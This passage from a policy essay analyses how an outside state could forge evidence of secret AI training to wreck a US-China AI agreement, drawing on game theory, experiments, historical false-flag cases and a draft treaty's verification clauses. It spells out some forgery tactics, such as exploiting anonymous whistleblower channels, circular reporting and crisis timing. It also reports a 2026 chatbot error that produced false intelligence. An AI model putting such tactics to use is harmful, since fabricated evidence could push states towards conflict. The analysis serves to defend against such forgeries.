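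The model also includes an extremist in the home country who knows the home leader's cost. Everybody knows that the extremist wants a hawkish home leader and a dovish rival. Before the leaders choose, the extremist may send a public message that costs nothing to send and offers no proof. It is not obvious why either leader should pay attention to it.

If the home leader is sure to be hawkish or sure to be dovish, a provocation can only make the rival more hawkish, which the extremist does not want, so the extremist keeps quiet. A provocation helps the extremist only when the home leader is a moderate who would stay dovish if left alone but would turn hawkish in response to a hawkish rival. The rival knows this, so on hearing a provocation, the rival infers that the home leader is about to turn hawkish and does the same. The home leader expects this and turns hawkish too, so both leaders'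 expectations prove correct, though neither wanted this result.

With the experiment's payoffs, the extremist should provoke when the home leader's cost lies between about 64 and 77, which happens in roughly 14 per cent of cases. The home leader then always turns hawkish, and the rival turns hawkish about 89 per cent of the time. Silence also makes the rival warier, because it shows that the home leader is not one of these persuadable moderates, who would have been dovish if left alone. Baliga and Sjöström compare this to the dog that did not bark in the Sherlock Holmes story. Taking provocation and silence together, the chance that both leaders are dovish falls from 25 per cent to about 5.

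The extremist's presence hurts both leaders however hawkish they are, including a home leader who is as hawkish as the extremist would like. As Baliga put it in Kellogg Insight's *A Strategy for Peace* (2012), "the tricky thing is that both sides have to ignore provocation." A promise to do so carries little information, because each leader would want the other to be dovish in any case. Domestic politics makes restraint harder still, because a leader who does not respond may look weak. If the reward for looking tough is large enough, ignoring the provocation is no longer a stable choice.

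A hawkish extremist is powerless when actions are strategic substitutes. Anything that made the rival more hawkish would make the home leader back down, which the extremist does not want. The extremist would therefore send the calming message whatever the home leader was like, so the message would carry no information. A pacifist could have some influence by organising a peace rally that leads the home leader to back down, although the rival would then become more aggressive. Baliga and Sjöström associate complements with the spiral of fear before the First World War, and substitutes with the 1930s, when weak deterrence emboldened Hitler.

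An AI agreement looks more like the case of complements. If A believes that B is training in secret, A loses more by keeping to the limit, and so has more reason to leave. Substitutes would describe it better if B seemed so far ahead that A preferred to make terms. A small chance of that would not save the agreement, since Baliga and Sjöström find that provocation still works when there is a small chance that the rival will back down, and fails only when that chance is large.

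### What changes when the outsider forges evidence

Talk alone would be of little use to State C. The extremist in the model is credible because its interest in provoking depends on the home leader's type, so its message carries information. State C wants A and B to be hostile to each other whatever their leaders are like, so it would always send the provocative message, and both leaders would know that. Baliga and Sjöström prove the corresponding result for a pacifist who wants both leaders to be dovish when actions are complements. An outsider who openly wants a quarrel therefore needs evidence as well as words, and it needs to hide where the evidence came from.

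The leaders in the model are also never deceived about each other, since their expectations are correct on average. A forged dossier changes q directly by giving A a false belief about what B has done. Take a leader whose cost is 60 under the experiment's payoffs. If that leader thinks there is a one-half probability that the other will be hawkish, staying dovish is better by 12.5 points. Once the probability passes two thirds, being hawkish is better. A dossier that raises A's estimate from 50 to 70 per cent would therefore be enough, even if A still doubted that B was cheating. C needs to fool only one side, because once A leaves the agreement, B has a real reason to leave too.

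Forgery, unlike the extremist's messages, becomes less effective as people come to expect it. Suppose A thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that B is cheating, and that an incriminating dossier would have a 30 per cent chance of turning up if B were cheating and a 1 per cent chance if it were not. If nobody forges dossiers, finding one raises A's belief to about 77 per cent. If there is also a 5 per cent chance that somebody would forge one whether or not B is cheating, the same dossier raises A's belief to only about 38 per cent. The first convincing forgery under an AI agreement would therefore probably be more likely to succeed than the fifth.

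Evdokimov and Garfagnini point out that an extremist who spoke to each leader privately would have no influence, because they would always tell the rival whatever was most likely to keep it dovish. A forged dossier, however, can work in private, and B cannot rebut a document it has never seen. Publishing the dossier would put public pressure on A's leaders to respond, but it would also invite experts to look for mistakes.

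Baliga and Sjöström's extremist knows the home leader well, but a foreign service may not know A's leaders at all. Baliga and Sjöström also consider an ill-informed provocateur and find that this provocateur is more likely to gain when tension is already high. In calm times, provocation may backfire by making the rival hawkish while the home leader stays dovish. This suggests that a foreign forger would wait for a crisis, while an insider who knew which leaders were wavering could act earlier.

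*Epistemic Disturbance in the Graph Model for Conflict Resolution* (2026) models false evidence differently, as an action that changes what others believe about a threat without changing any physical facts. In this model, evidence that an opponent has a threatening option can only make a decision-maker more inclined to stay put. Evidence that the opponent's threat is weak, or that the decision-maker's own options are better than it thought, can unsettle a stable situation. For example, a government that believed in a threat loses its reason to hold back if it receives evidence against the threat and assumes there is no threat when the evidence conflicts.

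The two models reach different conclusions because they include different fears. Baliga and Sjöström's moderate leaders fear being the only dove, while the decision-makers in the graph model hold back because they fear the opponent's response. Leaders considering a strike on a secret training site would feel both fears. A's analysts should therefore be especially suspicious of a dossier that combines evidence of an alarming breach with assurances that B would not or could not retaliate.

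A's leaders could also be wrong about who is involved. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) models an agent that has found a neighbour and can attack it, cooperate with it or leave it alone, but can never be sure that no one else is there. The means of attack include "a warning that brings someone else's strike". In one worked example, with a known aggressor and a short horizon, striking is the better choice as long as the agent puts the chance of unseen agents acting at no more than about 44 per cent. With a longer horizon of two hundred steps, that threshold drops to about 4 per cent. The model is very abstract and concerns only survival, but it shows why an argument for striking B is flawed if it treats A and B as the only players.

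### Provocation in the laboratory

Evdokimov and Garfagnini tested Baliga and Sjöström's theory with paid participants. Each player chose between a hawkish and a dovish action, which the experimenters gave the neutral labels A and B. Before choosing, players privately saw their own cost of acting hawkishly, between 0 and 95 points. If both players were dovish, each earned 95 points. If only one was dovish, that player earned 10 and the hawkish player earned 105 minus their cost. If both were hawkish, each earned 95 minus their own cost.

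The experiment had three versions. In the baseline, two players chose between a hawkish and a dovish action without any outsider. The other two versions added an outsider, who saw Player 1's cost and publicly recommended one of the actions before the players chose. In one, the outsider was a peacemaker who earned most when both players were dovish. In the other, the outsider was a provocateur who earned most when Player 1 was hawkish and Player 2 dovish. All three participants knew the outsider's payoffs, so the players had no reason to mistake the provocateur for a neutral adviser.

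The participants did not behave as the theory predicted. The third parties' messages carried no private information about Player 1's cost, so the third parties were not using what they knew as a strategic provocateur should. Still, hawkish messages made hawkish play more likely and dovish messages made it less likely, and the effect was statistically significant. The sender's identity hardly mattered, as players were no less likely to be hawkish after a dovish message from a peacemaker than after one from a provocateur.

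Evdokimov and Garfagnini explain this with an idea of Thomas Schelling's. When people want to coordinate and have no obvious way to do it, a third party can supply one "by his power to make a dramatic suggestion". A hawkish message draws attention to the hawkish action, each player suspects that the other has noticed it too, and taking the same action begins to look sensible. If people respond to a suggestion from someone whose bias they know, A's officials might react to the dossier's accusation even while they doubt its source.

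The experiment also gives a reason for calm, because the provocateur's presence did not change the overall likelihood of conflict. With these payoffs, the theory predicts that it should raise hawkish play from 50 per cent to around 80 per cent for Player 1 and 75 per cent for Player 2. The peacemaker's presence did reduce hawkish play, although the theory predicts no effect. Participants were apparently open to suggestion but did not fall into the self-confirming panic that Baliga and Sjöström describe.

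A second test, in Khan's (2017) *Essays in the Experimental Analysis of Conflict*, found even less. Khan recruited 160 people at the University of Birmingham for two experiments, each comparing 40 participants who received a recommendation with 40 who did not. Participants were sorted into four types, from those for whom aggression was always best to those for whom peace was. The recommendations came from a computer that could not lie. It was given one player's type and recommended aggression if that player was a moderate and peace otherwise. Participants knew this rule.

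Aggressive play rose in some sessions with recommendations, but never by a statistically significant amount. Khan then ran the second experiment with a heavier loss for anyone who played peacefully against an aggressor, and the result was the same. Participants may have ignored the recommendation, or the peaceful option may have looked safe and fair, since it paid both players equally. But the groups were small. Even if a recommendation had raised aggressive play from 50 to 70 per cent, a comparison of two groups of 40 would have missed the increase about half the time.

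Participants in both experiments received advice, with a few pounds or points at stake. Nobody showed them false evidence that the other player had already broken a promise. Such evidence would probably move people more than advice does, since it gives them a reason as well as a suggestion. Governments, however, have analysts, allies and weeks to check it. The results suggest that hostile messages from a known partisan can shift behaviour a little, but they do not support the idea that an outsider can easily start a conflict.

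### Would a great-power war not hurt the forger too?

The risk of war is a strong reason for State C not to forge evidence, because a war between the two leading powers would be a disaster for almost everyone. If w is the chance that the forgery leads to such a war and X is what the forger would lose in it, forging is worthwhile only if p × G > K + d × P + w × X. With the earlier numbers and a 20 per cent chance of identification, the margin was 3 before counting the risk of war. If X is 1,000, ten times the value of the prize, forging becomes a net loss once the chance of war exceeds 3 in 1,000.

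A careful government might decide the risk was too high, but w could be lower than that. Kempkey and colleagues divide the path from a small conflict to a great-power war into stages, in which the great powers take opposite sides, the confrontation escalates and efforts to calm it fail. A forged accusation would have to pass through similar stages to cause a war, and most would presumably stop at sanctions or withdrawal. A forger that wants only to end the agreement can persuade itself that A and B are too sensible to fight over a data centre. Their reputation for caution makes war less likely, but it also makes the forgery look safer.

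The outsider in Baliga and Sjöström's model wants the rival to be dovish, so any increase in the rival's hostility hurts it. It provokes anyway when it gains more from the change in the home leader's behaviour. With the experiment's payoffs, the outsider is better off in only about 31 per cent of cases than it would be if nobody listened to it, because even its silence alarms the rival. Even so, it may choose to provoke when the moment comes.

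The objection also assumes that the forger has something to lose. A government facing defeat and overthrow may regard a wider war as no worse than what is already coming, which brings X close to zero. A few groups want catastrophe. Kydd and Walter's list of terrorist organisations gives the aims of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, as seizing power in Japan and hastening the apocalypse. For such a group, w × X is a gain and belongs on the other side of the inequality. These groups are rare, and their p should be low because they usually have poor access to governments, but the threat of war will not deter them.

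Factions and companies fall between the desperate and the apocalyptic and the cautious trading state, and they may not think about war at all. A company that wants a competitor sanctioned would suffer only a tiny part of the harm from a great-power war, and would probably treat that risk as somebody else's problem. An official who believes that B is secretly winning the race may think the agreement itself is leading to war, or to defeat without one. That official would see a forged dossier as a way to make the country safer, and would take warnings about conflict as more reason to act soon.

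## Cases in which false evidence moved states

The participants in those experiments had only a recommendation to go on. Governments have several times received stronger false evidence, such as a staged attack, a forged document or an invented statement. None of these cases concerned AI agreements, but the governments' reactions are the best available guide to how a government might treat a dossier about secret training. In the most recent case, a chatbot produced the false evidence and nobody intended to deceive.

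### Bombs in Egypt, 1954

In the summer of 1954, Israeli military intelligence ordered a small cell of Egyptian Jews to set off bombs in American, British and Egyptian buildings in Cairo and Alexandria. Some Israeli officials feared that the United States would sell arms to Gamal Abdel Nasser's government and that Britain would withdraw its troops from the Suez Canal, where they formed a buffer between Egypt and Israel. Both Western powers might reconsider if Nasser seemed unable to keep order. Israel was in the position of State C, Egypt was the accused, and the Western governments were the audience.

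The Lavon affair is named after Pinhas Lavon, Israel's defence minister at the time. The Israeli Ministry of Defense's archive page, *The Lavon affair*, describes it as a false-flag operation meant to be blamed on groups including the Muslim Brotherhood, Egyptian Communists and "unspecified malcontents". *The Lavon Affair* (Weiss, 2013) quotes instructions to the cell that the "Israeli origin should be totally covered".

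The cell bombed the Alexandria post office on 2 July and American libraries in both cities on 14 July. The Egyptian press called them electrical fires, according to Raseef22's *The Lavon Affair, Mossad's First Operation in Egypt*, although a police investigator had found red phosphorus at one scene. The plan was failing at first because hardly anyone realised there had been an attack.

Then a device caught fire in the pocket of one of the bombers, Philip Natanson, as he approached a cinema. Raseef22 dates this to 23 July in Alexandria, and JTA's *Lavon affair still riles Israel* (2004) also places it in Alexandria, but Weiss puts it in Cairo on 27 July. Raseef22 describes a police captain who happened to be passing, while Weiss writes that the Egyptians had a fire engine waiting, probably because the cell's Israeli handler, Avri Elad, had betrayed it. The members all knew one another, and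 Natanson's interrogation led the police to the rest.

On 5 October, Egypt's interior minister announced that his government had broken up an Israeli sabotage network. A court tried the prisoners from 11 December to 27 January, acquitted two and sentenced two to death. None of this changed Western policy as the planners wanted. Britain and Egypt had agreed the main terms of the British withdrawal on 27 July, and they signed the treaty on 19 October.

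Israel's denial was the falsehood that did move a state. Prime Minister Moshe Sharett, who had not been told about the operation in advance, described the trial to parliament as the persecution of innocent Jews, and the Israeli press compared Egypt with Nazi Germany. The executions caused an outcry in Israel. Weiss argues that this gave David Ben-Gurion, who had returned as defence minister, the public support he wanted for a raid on Gaza on 28 February 1955, in which Israeli troops killed 39 Egyptians.

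Weiss also links the raid to Nasser's purchase of Soviet-bloc arms, the loss of Western money for the Aswan Dam, the nationalisation of the canal and the war of 1956. The first link is plausible, since the raid exposed how weak Egypt's army was. The later ones are less certain, because each required a further decision by a government with other reasons for making it. Weiss concedes that secrecy still hampers every account of the affair.

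At an Israeli inquiry in January 1955 into who had ordered the bombings, Elad presented an order bearing Lavon's signature. The inquiry could not decide whether Lavon or the head of military intelligence, Benjamin Gibli, was responsible, and Lavon resigned in February. A later secret investigation concluded that Elad had lied and that the order was a forgery. Israel let three of the bombers acknowledge their part on television in 1975. In 2005 its president honoured the nine agents, ending what Reuters' *Israel honors 9 Egyptian spies* called half a century of "reticence and recrimination". Egypt had identified Israel as the responsible state within about three months, but Israel has never officially established which of its officials gave the order.

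### The Niger uranium papers, 2001 to 2003

The forged papers that reached the highest level of government described a uranium sale from Niger to Iraq. They included an agreement for 500 tonnes a year of yellowcake, a uranium concentrate that a state can process into reactor fuel or bomb material. Iraq was under UN sanctions, so such a purchase would have been strong evidence of a secret nuclear weapons programme.

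US officials acted on reports about the papers for a year before any of them saw the papers. The US Senate Intelligence Committee's 2004 report on pre-war intelligence describes the sequence of events. The CIA circulated a first account of the deal on 15 October 2001. It came from a foreign intelligence service that journalists later identified as Italy's. A second account, on 5 February 2002, contained what appeared to be the agreement's exact wording. Vice President Dick Cheney asked for more information, and the CIA sent a retired ambassador, Joseph Wilson, to Niger.

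Wilson came back doubting that any sale had taken place. He also reported that a former prime minister of Niger recalled being approached on behalf of an Iraqi delegation in 1999 and had suspected that the Iraqis wanted uranium. The committee found that most analysts took Wilson's report as support for the original story. The State Department's intelligence bureau took it as support for its own view that a sale was unlikely, and in October 2002 called the claims "highly dubious".

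The papers themselves arrived on 9 October 2002, when an Italian journalist, Elisabetta Burba, gave copies to the US embassy in Rome. She had got them from Rocco Martino, an Italian who sold information. Within about a week, a State Department analyst suspected forgery. One paper described an absurd military alliance against the major powers and carried the same odd-looking stamp as the uranium papers. The CIA did not follow this up. In 2005, a presidential commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction, led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, concluded that the agencies had failed to check "transparently forged" documents in time.

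On 28 January 2003, President George W. Bush told Congress that the British government had learned of recent Iraqi attempts to buy significant quantities of uranium in Africa. The CIA had persuaded the White House to drop a similar line from a speech the previous October. A week after the address, the United States gave copies of the papers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate.

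The inspectors needed about a month to identify the forgery. They compared the papers with genuine correspondence from Niger and public records, and found that one letter from 2000 bore the name of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989. On 7 March 2003 the agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the UN Security Council that the documents were "not authentic" and that the allegations about the sale were unfounded. The invasion of Iraq began thirteen days later. The forgery did not cause the war, as the US government had several other arguments for it, and exposing the forgery did not delay the invasion.

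No government has publicly named the person who made the papers. The FBI investigated, brought no charges, and reportedly came to believe the motive was money. If so, the forger may have had no plan to influence American policy. Forgers who work for money need only please a buyer, so the value that G had for State C, the collapse of an agreement or a war, would not affect their decisions.

### How one source came to look like several

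The forged papers gained credence through circular reporting, in which several reports seem independent but go back to one source. In November 2002 a French official told the State Department that France believed Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger. This looked like confirmation from a country that knew Niger well, since Niger was a former French colony and French companies ran its uranium mines. According to the Senate committee, the US government learned on 4 March 2003 that the French had based their assessment on the same papers. The Silberman-Robb commission found that mistakes in the papers also appeared in the text the CIA had received from Italy in February 2002, so that report had come from them too.

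A likelihood ratio measures how much such confirmation should count. It is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the sale took place, and that a report from a friendly service is five times as probable if it did as if it did not. One report raises the chance to about 36 per cent, and three independent reports of the same quality raise it to about 93 per cent. If all three come from one set of papers, the second and third add nothing, and the chance stays at about 36 per cent.

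Analysts make this mistake easily because intelligence services protect their sources. A service that shares a conclusion with an ally often does not say how it reached it, so the ally cannot see that both have relied on the same papers. Each retelling also takes the claim further from the documents, and only someone who had the pages could see the errors in them, such as the embassy stamp and the long-departed minister.

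Britain's claim that Iraq sought uranium from Africa remains in dispute. The Butler review, an official British inquiry, concluded in 2004 that the claim was well founded. It found that Britain had other intelligence and had not seen the forged papers when it published the claim in September 2002. But in June 2003, CIA analysts told the agency's director that, without the forged papers, they no longer had enough evidence of their own to conclude that Iraq had sought uranium abroad. Exposing a forgery does not settle whether a claim is true when other intelligence also supports it.

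### Two false threats to Pakistan

Late on 28 November 2008, while gunmen from Pakistan were still fighting in Mumbai, President Asif Ali Zardari of Pakistan took a phone call from a man who said he was Pranab Mukherjee, India's foreign minister. The caller threatened military action. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn, which broke the story on 6 December, reported that Zardari's staff had skipped the usual checks on the caller because of the crisis. Pakistan put its air force on high alert, and some aircraft flew with live ammunition.

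The alarm soon reached Washington. Condoleezza Rice, then the US secretary of state, recalls in her memoir *No Higher Honor* (2011) that she asked Mukherjee about the threat and he told her he had made none. The immediate danger passed within about a day. Mukherjee then publicly denied making the call, but Pakistan's information minister maintained that it had come from a number at the Indian foreign ministry. A year later, Dawn reported that investigators had traced it to a smuggled mobile phone used by Omar Saeed Sheikh, a militant in a Pakistani prison over the kidnapping of the American journalist Daniel Pearl. Neither government has published a finding. If Dawn was right, one prisoner with no money and no access to secret material caused serious alarm in two nuclear powers.

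James Johnson's article on catalytic war opens with a cruder case, a false report from 2016. On 20 December, the website AWD News reported that Israel's defence minister had threatened to destroy Pakistan with nuclear weapons if it sent troops to Syria. It attributed the threat to Moshe Ya'alon, who had resigned in May. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, posted a reply on 23 December. Israel issued a denial the next day, which the Modern War Institute article also mentions. Neither country moved its forces in response.

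In *How Iran spreads disinformation around the world* (2018), the journalists Jack Stubbs and Christopher Bing included AWD News in a network of sites that pushed Iranian propaganda. Asif told them that the episode had been a learning experience. Their investigation indicates that a third state was probably the source of a false threat between two nuclear powers. It does not establish that Iran hoped for a nuclear exchange. The site published many invented stories, and its operators may simply have wanted readers.

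Both falsehoods collapsed quickly, partly because they concerned threats, which have no force once their supposed authors disown them. Mukherjee's denial was therefore enough for Pakistan, even though he might also have denied a call he had made. A denial from State B would not settle an accusation of secret training so easily.

### Qatar, 2017

Shortly after midnight on 24 May 2017, the website of Qatar's state news agency published remarks attributed to the emir, Sheikh Tamim bin Hamad Al Thani. They were friendly towards Iran and Hamas, and suggested that President Trump might not last long in office. Within hours, Qatar announced that hackers had planted them, but Saudi and Emirati broadcasters went on treating them as genuine. Within about a day, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates began blocking Qatari news sites, including Al Jazeera, and Egypt and Bahrain did the same.

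On 5 June the four governments broke off diplomatic relations with Qatar and closed land, sea and air routes to it. Later that month they presented thirteen demands, including closing Al Jazeera, reducing ties with Iran and shutting a Turkish military base. These three demands concerned long-standing Qatari policies that the four states disliked regardless of what the emir had said that night. Three of the states had already withdrawn their ambassadors from Qatar for much of 2014. The blockade lasted until January 2021.

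On 16 July 2017, The Washington Post reported that American intelligence officials had learned that senior members of the UAE government discussed the plan on 23 May, the day before the hack. The officials did not know whether the UAE had carried out the hack itself or paid somebody else to do it. The UAE's ambassador in Washington denied that his country was involved, and the intelligence remains secret.

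If the officials were right, one of the accusers forged the evidence, so the accusation was partly in bad faith. It would still have been a false flag for any of the other three governments that believed the remarks. Outsiders cannot tell whether any did, and the governments' demands suggest that it may not have mattered much. Qatar exposed the forgery almost at once but was still punished for more than three years. By the time it exposed the forgery, the published remarks had given governments that already wanted a confrontation something to show their own publics.

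### The Chinese ship, 2026

In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The episode became public on 18 September, when CNN published *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). Nobody forged the evidence, so the case shows only how a military organisation behaves once false evidence is inside it.

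The error began when an analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and wrongly identified the cargo. According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), it is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or built for the government. The analyst then used AI again to put the result into the standard format of an intelligence report, and circulated it. Schuler (2026) points out in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the familiar format made the flawed analysis look like an ordinary intelligence product.

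Military aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board when officials re-examined the intelligence, found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and stopped the operation. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits an analyst with the discovery, but the other summaries of CNN's story credit the officials. The officials' role is more likely, since the analyst had accepted the chatbot's answer and sent it out.

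The ship continued on its voyage, and CNN's sources knew of comparable earlier errors, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war". The claim about war is a guess, because nobody knows how China would have responded to a boarding. CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying. The American command for the region offered no comment at first, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

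Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, then asked the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence to give inspectors general unrestricted access to examine the affair. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) notes that their statement did not independently establish what had happened. The public account therefore depends largely on four anonymous sources, who agree on the central claim that preparations were well advanced before anyone checked the evidence behind the report.

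As with the Niger papers, people relied on a summary when the material that would have refuted it was available, or would have been if they had asked. A forger who got State C's dossier into A's system as a routine report would benefit from the same habit. An AI accusation would also resemble the one against the Chinese ship, which concerned cargo that nobody could identify from outside.

### How quickly governments acted, and how slowly they learned

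Times in the table run from when the false evidence first reached its audience. Exposure means someone showed or credibly announced that the evidence was false, and attribution means someone publicly identified who was behind it.

| Case | Time to action | Time to exposure | Time to attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt, 1954 | No Western action | About 3 weeks | About 3 months, by Egypt; Israeli agents confirmed it in 1975 |
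| Niger papers | 15 months, to the president's speech | Nearly 17 months from the first report; 5 from the papers' arrival | No official finding |
| Hoax call, 2008 | Hours, to an air force alert | About a day | About a year, by a newspaper; no official finding |
| False Israeli threat, 2016 | 3 days, to a minister's reply | 4 days | Nearly 2 years, by journalists |
| Qatar, 2017 | About a day, to the blocking of websites; 12 days, to the blockade | Hours, by Qatar | 53 days, by unnamed US officials; the UAE denies it |
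| Chinese ship, 2026 | Not public; aircraft were in the air | Before the boarding | No forger |

The public did not learn who was responsible in less than seven weeks in any of the five cases with a forger. If State A received a dossier at the start of a hundred-day training run, the run would be almost half over after seven weeks. In the three cases that began with a forged statement or call, the first reaction came within three days. A government should therefore expect to decide how to respond before it knows who sent the evidence. It can often learn much sooner that the evidence is false, which is more urgent to know. Attribution may also be wrong, as it almost was with Olympic Destroyer, malware that struck the 2018 Winter Olympics and contained false clues about its origin.

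The quickest reactions were also the easiest to reverse. Pakistan could stand its aircraft down, and a minister could stop posting. The most serious actions, the invasion of Iraq and the blockade of Qatar, came from governments that had other reasons to act, and exposing the forgeries stopped neither. These cases give little support to the fear that a single forgery could push two calm and unwilling powers into war, and much more to the fear that one could push a government already leaning towards sanctions or withdrawal into acting, or give it a justification.

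That distinction is less comforting during a crisis. The hoax call reached Zardari while the Mumbai attack was still going on, and the report on the Chinese ship circulated in wartime. In both cases people skipped or postponed checks they would normally have made. A phone call to the supposed caller defused the situation in 2008, and another look at the original intelligence did so in 2026. Both checks took very little time, but the danger was that nobody would make them before someone fired.

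These six cases are not a representative sample of all false evidence. The public rarely learns of forgeries that analysts recognise and put aside, or of provocations that leaders decide to ignore. Forgeries that nobody detects remain in the record as genuine evidence. Suppose forgers try to deceive governments a hundred times. Analysts quietly discard eighty of the forgeries, fifteen provoke a reaction and later come to light, and five provoke a reaction and are never detected. Historians would know of only fifteen forgeries, all of which moved a government and were eventually exposed. But only a fifth of the hundred forgeries worked, and a quarter of the successful ones were never detected.

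The times in the table also cover only falsehoods that somebody exposed, so they understate how long a good forgery might last. Some disputes never reach a clear verdict. The argument over the international investigation of the 2018 chemical attack in Douma, Syria, for example, continues. The cases can therefore show how a government comes to act on false evidence, but readers cannot use them to estimate how likely the next forgery is to succeed or how likely investigators are to find its author.

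## How an accusation could lead to sanctions, collapse or a strike under an AI agreement

Most of the governments in those cases reacted before any agreed procedure could slow them down. An AI agreement would probably contain such a procedure, and the November 2025 MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues has the most detailed one so far. It sets up a joint Executive Council, in which the United States and China decide by consensus, and a Coalition Technical Body (CTB) that monitors daily. Articles X, XI and XII cover evidence, disputes and the use of force. In the example, A and B are the Council's two members.

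### How the dossier would arrive

The dossier could reach State A through A's intelligence service or through the CTB. Under Article X, each of the two powers runs its own verification effort and judges its own sources. The CTB takes reports from member states and from individuals, who may stay anonymous.

An anonymous channel is useful because satellites cannot see what happens inside a military facility, and people working on a secret run may themselves be frightened by it. The draft bars governments from dismissing, prosecuting or harming anyone who reports a violation in good faith and with credible information, and requires them to offer such people asylum. But the draft has no test for telling a frightened engineer from somebody posing as one. The better the CTB protects a source's identity, the harder it is for anyone to check whether the source ever worked at the site.

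The whistleblower protection could also lead an innocent B to violate the agreement. If an insider appears to have leaked evidence, B's officials will want to find that person, and they cannot investigate a forgery without questioning people. Mistreating a whistleblower is a violation under the draft, so B could commit a breach by questioning its staff too roughly, even though the original accusation was false.

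The CTB must pass everything it receives to both powers unfiltered, because Scher and colleagues want neither side to suspect it of hiding things. A's leaders would therefore get the raw dossier whatever the CTB's analysts thought of it. B would also get a copy and could point out mistakes in it within days. B could lose that chance if the dossier went to A's own service, which may keep it secret to protect the source. The draft does not explain how the CTB can share everything with B and still hide a whistleblower's identity.

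At this stage, the main obstacle to a forgery is the chip record. Under Articles V and VI, every cluster larger than sixteen H100s sits in a declared facility, and the CTB tracks new production. The alleged run would need about 23,000 chips, and A could ask where they came from. A complete record would discredit the dossier. But companies sold many chips before any agreement, and Scher and colleagues expect each power to assume that the other is hiding some.

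### Five days, and a vote that B can block

If A takes the matter to B under Article XI, B has 36 hours to acknowledge the inquiry and five days to explain itself. Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days. They chose five because AI develops quickly, and they hope the deadline is short enough that governments will wait for a ruling before using force.

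If the explanation does not satisfy A, A can ask for a challenge inspection. Once the Council approves, B must open the site within 24 hours. Until then, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles as they leave. Both A and B must accept the inspectors. If the Council agreed at once, inspectors could be inside about six days after A's first inquiry, by which time the alleged run would have advanced by 6 per cent.

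A forgery would be most likely to fail at the inspection stage. Nobody could remove 23,000 chips in a day under observation, so an empty hall would be strong evidence in B's favor. If the hall held chips that served customers, inspectors could examine what the chips were doing. But an inspection clears only the site it covers, and C may supply another address. The draft caps challenge inspections at twenty a year in any one country, which protects B from unlimited inspections but also limits how many false leads B can disprove.

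The Council takes every proactive decision by consensus, so B can block an inspection on its own territory, a finding of noncompliance and every penalty in Article XI: extra monitoring, the surrender of chips, a call for sanctions and a recommendation to use force. Neither power would probably sign an agreement that let its rival find it guilty, and the veto protects an innocent B from a collective verdict based on forged evidence. It also prevents the Council from ever confirming a real violation by B unless B agrees. A could appeal to the UN Security Council instead, but the United States and China both have a veto there too.

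B may well refuse an inspection even if it is innocent, perhaps because the site is a military computing centre, or because B might think that agreeing would reward a false charge and invite more. A would probably read the refusal as guilt. Scher and colleagues cite the 1998 bombing of Iraq, which followed Iraq's obstruction of UN weapons inspectors, as a precedent for forcible action. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the 2003 invasion, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991.

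Countries without a seat on the Council have no veto, so if C forged evidence against one of them, A and B would only have to agree with each other.

### Acting alone on "credible evidence"

When the Council is deadlocked, A can still invoke Article XII. It lets any party take "Protective Actions" when there is credible evidence that a state is pursuing superintelligence in breach of the agreement, or is about to. These actions include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military attacks on AI facilities. They must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Sanctions, visa bans, asset restrictions or an appeal to the Security Council should come first, except in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations".

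The draft does not define credible evidence, and it does not require A to have a second independent source or to show B the evidence. Article I commits the parties to the dispute process as a way to avoid unnecessary force, but Article XII does not require A to finish that process before acting. A skilful forgery is credible evidence in the ordinary sense, so A could attack because of one and reasonably believe that it had kept to the agreement. The exception for emergencies weakens the text further, because urgency depends on how close the alleged run is to completion, and A's only information about that may come from the dossier.

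Article II makes the forger's task easier still, because they have to fake only the size of a training run, not its purpose. Article XII covers activities aimed at superintelligence, so A would ordinarily need some evidence of what B was trying to build. Under Article II, however, unauthorised development over the limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". This presumption is sound, because nobody can reliably predict what a large training run will produce and a cheat would always claim a modest purpose. But it applies equally to a run at twice the limit and one at a hundred times the limit. It also covers further training of an older model, for which the limit is only 10^23 FLOP.

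Once A had acted, it would have to publish a statement naming its targets and the conditions under which it would stop, but the statement would not have to include the evidence. The other parties promise not to treat a measured action as a provocation and not to retaliate. If the case were forged, B would have promised to accept an attack while knowing it had done nothing, and few governments would keep that promise.

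B might also struggle to end the action. A must stop when the coalition certifies that the prohibited activity has ceased, when B has verifiably given up or destroyed the chips, or when A decides that the threat is over. B cannot show that it has stopped an activity it never began, so its quickest way out might be to surrender chips it had been using lawfully.

The Council reviews every action afterwards and can penalise abusive ones. But A sits on the Council, so it can block a finding against itself, just as B could.

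Scher and colleagues acknowledge that "no agreement can prevent a party from taking protective actions" that it considers necessary. They wrote down the conditions for such actions because they think clear consequences deter cheating and explicit limits make abuse less likely. The second point is fair, since a frightened A could attack even without Article XII. The draft gives A several days, a channel to B and a way to inspect. Whether A uses them depends mostly on whether it believes it has time.

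### The same dossier without a treaty

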